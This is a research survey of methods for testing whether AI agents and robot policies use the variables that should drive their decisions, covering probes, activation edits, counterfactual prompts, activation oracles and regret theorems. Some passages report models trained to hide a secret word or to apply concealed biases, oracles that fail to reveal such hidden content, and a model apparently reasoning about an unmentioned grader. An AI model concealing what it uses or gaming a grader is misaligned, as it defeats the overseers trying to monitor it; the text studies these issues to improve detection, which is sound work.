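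Jia gave two language models either the full state, only the decisive field, or one of several controls. Both models always chose the right action when given the full state or the decisive field alone. When given only information about which actions are usually right, they chose correctly in 20.8 percent of cases. When the decisive field came from a different event, one model followed it in 95.8 percent of cases and the other in 53.3 percent. A simple check that the field belonged to the current event cut both rates to 3.3 percent.

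The decisive field contained the code of the action to take, which makes the perfect scores less impressive. In a harder test, six models had to find the files responsible for 300 real software problems. Adding the binding score to a set of other predictors raised the probability of ranking a random success above a random failure from 0.873 to 0.935. Jia specifies that "causal" here refers to changes in the prompt and the state given to the agent. The method can show that a fact fails to control the action, but an investigator would have to look inside the network to find out whether the fact was unused or overridden.

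### How an edit can mislead

An edit may push activations into a range that the network never produces, so that the behaviour reflects the disruption. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) masked attention in π0.5. Blocking the exchange between image and instruction tokens cut success on LIBERO's Long suite from 93.5 percent to 0. Also stopping the action tokens from reading the instruction raised success to 71.5 percent, so the policy can succeed in most trials without the exchange. The instruction tokens had probably become misleading once they could no longer read the images.

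Unnatural edits can also produce false successes, so a comparison with random edits is only useful if their size is realistic. Perales Valdes and Garg (2026), in *Editing the Goal*, redirected π0.5 to a different object or location by editing the activations of one goal word, without changing the instruction's text. They used *sparse autoencoders*, networks that re-express activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. With one type of autoencoder, replacing the word's features redirected the robot in up to 20 of 20 trials. With another type, random features redirected it in as many as 17 of 20, because the random edits were typically 16 to 54 times as large as the change from a real word swap. A simple difference vector of realistic size redirected the robot in 5 to 9 of 10 trials, while random vectors of the same size never did.

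When an edit has no effect, it may have missed where the network stores the variable. When Perales Valdes and Garg patched the goal word at successive layers, the patch redirected the robot up to layer 6 if the word gave a location, but only up to layer 2 if it named an object. Patching the rest of the instruction and the camera tokens as well worked up to layer 13, so the goal had evidently spread to other tokens by the middle layers. An investigator who edited only the word at layer 10 could wrongly conclude that the instruction does not affect the policy.

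*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* reports that the action expert also reads this information from only a few layers. In the robot policy MolmoBot, patching what the expert receives from layer 24 alone moved the arm more than halfway to the other object's path, while patching most other single layers had little effect.

Erasing one set of directions may not remove a variable that is encoded in several. According to *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), MolmoBot encodes its distance to the target in two nearly separate sets of directions, one for the approach and one for the last few centimetres. Erasing 32 directions from the approach set removed almost all linear information about long distances but left the short-range set readable. Deleting a single feature may miss a variable for the same reason. When Perales Valdes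 and Garg deleted 40 single features from π0.5, one at a time, success stayed at 80 percent or more in 39 cases.

When Okcu and colleagues steered gpt-oss-20b towards a chosen action, it worked in 3.6 percent of cases, the same rate as for a random direction. Replacing the activations of up to 12 final reasoning tokens redirected 20.8 percent of decisions at the best layer. But when they gave the model reasoning text from a different decision, it assigned an average probability of 60 to 67 percent to the action that text supported, and 13 to 17 percent to the action it had originally chosen. The activation edits may have had little effect because the model could still read the earlier text. Okcu and colleagues accept that their negative results do not show that the model does not use the encoded information.

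Backup pathways can hide a variable's use in the same way. In the original scenes, with the object in its usual place, π0.5 reached it in 249 of 250 episodes with the direct pathway masked and in 213 of 250 with the grounding pathway masked. Either result alone would suggest that the masked pathway hardly matters. Moving the object exposed the effects of both pathways because they then pointed to different places.

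Shi and colleagues found that π0.5 still succeeded 96.5 percent of the time on LIBERO's Goal suite when its action tokens could not read the instruction. Blocking the exchange between image and instruction tokens instead cut success to 11.5 percent, close to the 10 percent limit for a policy that cannot tell the ten tasks apart. π0.5 therefore uses the instruction, even though its action tokens do not need to read it directly. In OpenVLA, stopping the action tokens from reading the instruction reduced success to 0 on every suite. Because the pathway differs between models, an investigator has to search for it again in each one.

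### Acting against the edit

A policy may respond to an edit of an encoded variable by moving in the opposite direction. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* edits the part of MolmoBot's activations that encodes the current angle of the robot's wrist. For each degree added, the policy's next movement turned the wrist about a third of a degree the other way. If the code were a command, the wrist would have turned one degree further instead. When the edit stayed in place at every step, the corrections accumulated until the wrist had turned 1.0 to 1.3 times the size of the edit in the opposite direction.

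The researchers call this a *compensation effect*. The edit changes the policy's internal estimate of its wrist position, so the policy corrects an error that does not exist. The gripper gave the opposite result. The researchers worked backwards from the action output to find an edit that would reverse the command to open or close, and the gripper followed the reversed command.

Compensation is evidence that the policy uses the variable, even though the action moves away from the edited value. A test that counts only movements towards that value would record a failure, and $E$ would be negative if the reference path followed the edit. The investigator therefore has to predict the direction of the response beforehand. That direction depends on whether the activations represent the robot's current state or its next movement.

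## Which tests remain usable on large models

Most of the tests so far come from mazes, games and individual robot policies. For a large model, such as a language model acting as an agent, nobody has a complete list of the variables that might matter, and retraining the model to test it is usually too expensive. In the table, "untested" marks uses that no study covered here has tried. The Claude models are from Anthropic, and GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-20b are from OpenAI.

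| Test | Must the investigator name the variable? | Data and access | How cost grows | Cases it detects | Largest demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on feature masks | Yes, as an input feature | An expert or a reward, and new training | Up to $2^n$ masks for $n$ features; retraining for each model | Discarded, unused or overridden, without separating them | Atari policies with 30 to 50 features; large models untested |
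| Changing the input | Yes | Outputs only, but valid pairs of inputs | A new set of pairs per variable; two runs of the model per pair | All four, without separating them | π0.5 for missing variables; Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 for variables that affect decisions |
| Searching for inputs the agent confuses | No | Many runs, often with the network's weights | A new search or adversary for each model | Any that the search can exploit, without separating them | KataGo |
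| Better-informed judge | No | The judge's predictions and the true outcomes | Matching gets harder as the hidden state grows | Depends on whether cases match on input, hidden state or action | Eight X-ray classifiers; hidden states untested |
| Consistency checks | No | Rewards, and runs that include unusual paths | New fits for each model; more data for larger hidden states | Discarded | Agents for small games; finished large agents untested |
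| Sensitivity analysis | No, but its strength must be assumed | Recorded decisions and outcomes | One analysis per effect | None by itself; it bounds an error | Text embeddings; hidden states of policies untested |
| Probes | Yes | Labels and activations | One small fit per variable, layer and position | Separates unused or overridden from the other two | gpt-oss-20b |
| Interventions inside the network | Yes | Activations that the investigator can edit | Trials at many layers and positions per variable | Separates unused from overridden | π0.5 for a missing variable; Claude Opus 4.6 for a planned rhyme |
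| Descriptions of activations in words | No | Activations, and a second model trained to describe them | Little per variable; a new describing model for each target | Reveals some encoded variables; cannot confirm that one is missing | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Varying the task widely | No | Many tasks with a known best score | More tasks as states and actions multiply | Any that lower the score on a tested task, without separating them | π0.5 on 59 new tasks; the formal procedure only in a 20-state simulation |

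None of the tests that work without a named variable can distinguish an unused variable from an overridden one. An investigator who wants to know how to repair a fault therefore eventually needs to name a candidate variable.

Feature masks are the least practical method on large models. A prompt does not divide into a fixed list of features, and the method trains new policies instead of examining the one in use.

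Probes need much less compute. A linear probe on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers has only 4,097 weights, so an investigator could fit one for each of a thousand variables. Labeling the data takes more work than fitting the probes, because each variable needs its own labels.

Changing the input works even if the developer keeps the model's weights private, so the main cost is building valid pairs.

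Consistency checks work without candidate variables but require many returns from similar situations. Few developers could repeat an hours-long software task thousands of times to collect them.

### Language models that propose the variables

A language model can supply the candidates and write the paired inputs. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this for three decisions: whether to interview a job applicant, approve a loan or admit a student. Their method has five steps:

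1. Show a language model 30 varied inputs, without any decisions, and ask which concepts could affect the decision.
2. For each concept, have a language model write two versions of each input, one that adds or strengthens the concept and one that removes it.
3. Drop concepts whose two versions also differ in other ways.
4. Run the tested model on both versions and count the pairs in which its decision flips.
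5. Report a concept if flips in one direction significantly outnumber flips in the other, and the model cites the concept as a reason in at most 30 percent of the flipped cases.

Across seven language models, the method rediscovered effects of gender and race that researchers had found by hand, and it found new effects. For example, QwQ-32B chose to interview applicants 4 percentage points more often if they spoke Spanish, though the job description mentioned no language.

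To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to apply specific biases. The method detected 34 of the 40 biases that the model was told to hide, and correctly filtered out all 40 that the model stated openly. All six misses came from the check on stated reasons, so this trial provides little evidence about how often the model that proposes variables would overlook one.

A model's visible reasoning is an incomplete record of what it considers. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.8 appeared to reason during training about a grader that neither its prompt nor its output mentioned.

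Arcuschin and colleagues looked for variables that affect a decision without appearing in the stated reasons. To find missing variables, an investigator would instead look for concepts that should change the decision but do not, and would also have to judge the right decision in each version. If no decision flips in 2,500 pairs, the true rate of flips is below about 0.12 percent with 95 percent confidence. A non-significant result in the original method is much weaker evidence that the model ignores a concept, because 50 flips in each direction would cancel out. The published results also use the same label for concepts that had no significant effect and concepts the language model never proposed for that system.

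The number of responses needed grows in proportion to the number of candidate concepts. Testing one concept on all 2,500 loan applications takes 5,000 responses, so testing 100 would take 500,000. Stopping early when the answer was already clear saved about a third of the responses. Writing valid pairs was also difficult, and the quality check removed 42 percent of the candidate concepts.

The main weakness is coverage. If a feature appears in 1 of every 100 inputs, a random sample of 30 would miss it about 74 percent of the time. A variable that never appears in the inputs is even harder to find, because the proposing model would have to generate it from general knowledge. In the planning benchmark by Tang and colleagues, language models were poor at requesting missing facts.

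AI agents can also propose variables and run the probes themselves. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a team of six agents a trained network that plays a box-pushing puzzle and asked them whether the network plans ahead. The team recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 findings (76 percent) in a human-written paper on the same network, while other AI research systems recovered 6 to 19 percent. The team was better at finding what the network encodes than at showing how the network uses it. The human-written paper appeared in 2025, so the agents' underlying models may have seen it in training, but the other systems' low scores suggest that memory alone was not enough to recover the findings.

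### Candidates from inside the network

Sparse autoencoder features can suggest variables that nobody thought to test. The features are unlabeled, so a person or a language model has to work out what each one represents.

A feature may also match a variable by chance. Suppose an investigator has ten labelled T-maze runs and 50,000 features, each with an independent 50% chance of being active on any run. On average, about 49 features will match the signal's colour perfectly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that autoencoders whose main components stayed at random values still did well at isolating known concepts and at editing a model's predictions. High scores on these two tests are therefore weak evidence that the features reflect what the network learned.

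Other methods train a language model to describe activations in words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) introduced models that receive another model's activations and answer questions about them, such as what secret word the other model is hiding, but the investigator still has to think of the questions.

*Natural language autoencoders* need no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two networks together. A verbaliser receives an activation $h$ and writes a short description, and a reconstructor uses only that description to produce an estimate $\hat h$ of the original activation. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. With $\bar h$ for the average activation, the measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

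$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

The finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. They helped explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated only the prompts into English, not the replies. Nobody had to propose the user's first language as a variable beforehand.

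Descriptions of a model's activations can also reveal information that the model does not report when asked. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify a writer's age group, a writer's native language or the period of a book. The model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself, for almost all of the 32 ways of asking. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so descriptions would have less to add if it took the same test.

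### Why a description can leave a variable out

A description may omit a variable even if the model represents it. Bazzani and Mossing give three possible explanations for an omission. The activation may not contain the information, the training objective may not reward mentioning it, or the verbaliser may not have learned to report it yet.

The second explanation matters most for small but important variables. If the signal's colour accounts for 0.1 percent of the variance in a T-maze agent's activations, leaving it out lowers the training score by at most 0.001, even though the colour decides the whole reward. Bazzani and Mossing found that late in training, descriptions became less informative about book periods and mathematical methods while reconstruction kept improving.

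A description can be detailed enough to identify an activation and still omit what an investigator needs. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time. Linear probes still classified the same activations better than the describing model did.

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, produced omissions on purpose. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to use a secret word internally without revealing it, then trained activation oracles on those copies. For copies that gave hints and had trained only on the secret-word task, they compared three kinds of oracle:

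| Oracle's training | Named the exact word | Named the word or something close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from the original model | 94% | 99% |
| Activations from a copy with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| Activations from a copy with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

Training on the same secret made the oracle worse at reporting it. A linear probe could still decode the word from the oracle's activations, so the failure arose when the oracle turned those activations into an answer. An investigator who relied on that answer could wrongly conclude that the tested model no longer represented the word.

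A natural language autoencoder's results also depend on which activations it is given. Bazzani and Mossing report that, for some secret words, it worked better on an early layer than on the layer it was trained on. They also tried averaging activations over many tokens, because describing every token of a long transcript takes too much compute. Averaging made the secret word harder to find because the signal was strong at only a few positions. For made-up facts that ran through a whole passage, averaging helped until the averaging window became longer than the passage.

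Positive results need checking too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions often contain false details, though these are usually on the right theme. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that. If a language model's final state differs for every prompt, the oracle could then report a variable that the model never uses.

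An accurate description of a model's activations may not show what controls its action. Bazzani and Mossing cite a comparison in which several methods for reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. A description can suggest what to test, but the investigator still has to change the input and observe the response.

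### What good performance implies

If an agent performs well enough on sufficiently varied tasks, its policy must reflect the variables those tasks depend on. Several theorems formalize this using regret, the shortfall in performance from the best possible policy.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes one decision and knows how its surroundings have changed. The decision must not affect the variables that determine the agent's reward, and the best policy must depend on how those variables behave. The agent must also have low regret after every change in a large class, which includes fixing any variable at a chosen value, such as forcing a car's brake light off.

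Under these assumptions, the agent's policies determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences the reward. When regret is small, the model's error grows in proportion to it. The theorem excludes finely balanced environments, such as the T-maze with the lamp, which raises the reward for both turns by exactly the same amount.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for goals that take many steps. They assume that:

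- the agent sees the whole state and follows a deterministic policy;
- the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other;
- for every goal with up to $n$ parts, the agent succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent.

Their procedure gives the agent choices between two incompatible goals. For example, one goal might require a certain action to open a door at most $k$ times in 100 attempts, and the other more than $k$ times. If the agent's preference switches when $k$ is about 30, its policy implies that the action opens the door about 30 percent of the time. If $P$ is the true probability of a transition and $\hat P$ the one inferred from the policy, then for $n>1$

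$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

We can reverse this to obtain a test. If the inferred probability is wrong by $\varepsilon$, rearranging gives

$$1-\delta\le\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Suppose the true probability is 0.5 and the agent's policy implies 0.7. With $n=101$, the right-hand side is 0.125, so there must be a goal on which the agent succeeds at most 12.5 percent as often as the best possible agent. With $n=11$, the right-hand side is 1.25, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the agent fails on any goal. An agent with a sufficiently inaccurate model must therefore have regret on some task, provided the tasks are long enough. Richens and colleagues prove that for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, even perfect performance gives no information about the transition probabilities.

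The test can miss rare events. If an event has a probability of 1 percent, $n$ is 101 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the formula allows an error of 1.5 percentage points, so an agent that treats the event as impossible could still meet the standard.

The number of goals required is another obstacle. According to *What Capable Agents Must Know*, the size of a complete set grows in proportion to the product of the number of actions, the square of the number of states, and $n$. With 20 states, 5 actions and $n=50$, a complete set has on the order of 100,000 goals. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified procedure in a random environment of this size. It recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely on some goals. A language-model agent meets far too many situations for a complete test, so an investigator can test only a sample of them.

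The T-maze does not meet the assumption that the agent sees the whole state, because the signal disappears after the first square. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, extend the argument to memory. They consider two environments that look the same to the agent at some point but require different actions there. Every near-optimal policy must reach that point with probability at least $\rho$, by step $T$ at the latest, and the right actions must be better than all others by at least $g$. If the agent's memory has the same distribution in both environments at that point, its loss in at least one of them must be at least

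$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,\gamma^{T}g$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If we treat green and purple runs as the two environments and ignore discounting, $\rho$ is 1 and $g$ is 2, so the agent must lose at least 1 on one colour. If good policies reached the junction on only 1 run in 100, the guaranteed loss would be just 0.01.

Yamin and colleagues illustrate the result with a similar maze in which a hidden setting swaps the effects of "up" and "down". Agents with memory succeeded in 75 to 88 percent of runs, compared with 19 percent for an agent without memory. On the first visit to the junction, a linear probe could not identify the setting in any agent. After the agents had tried one arm and returned, the probe was 97 to 100 percent accurate for those with memory and still at chance for the one without.

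Average scores give weaker guarantees. *What Capable Agents Must Know* considers agents that bet on whether an outcome will follow a given series of actions. Suppose an agent's memory merges two histories that call for opposite bets, and this matters in a share $q$ of the tests. If the true probabilities are at least $m$ away from one half, in opposite directions, the average regret is at least

$$\frac{q}{2}\cdot\frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

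For near-certain outcomes, as in the T-maze, this approaches $q/2$. If the colour matters in 1 of every 100 tests, an agent that has lost it has an average regret of at least about 0.5 percent. An agent with an average regret of 2 percent could still have lost the colour. Reporting regret separately for the tests where the colour matters would expose the loss.

None of these theorems shows which of the four faults caused a failure, because regret measures only what the agent does. Hou and Zhao's new tasks for familiar robot scenes apply the same idea on a larger scale and have the same limit, since a low score can also reflect a lack of skill.
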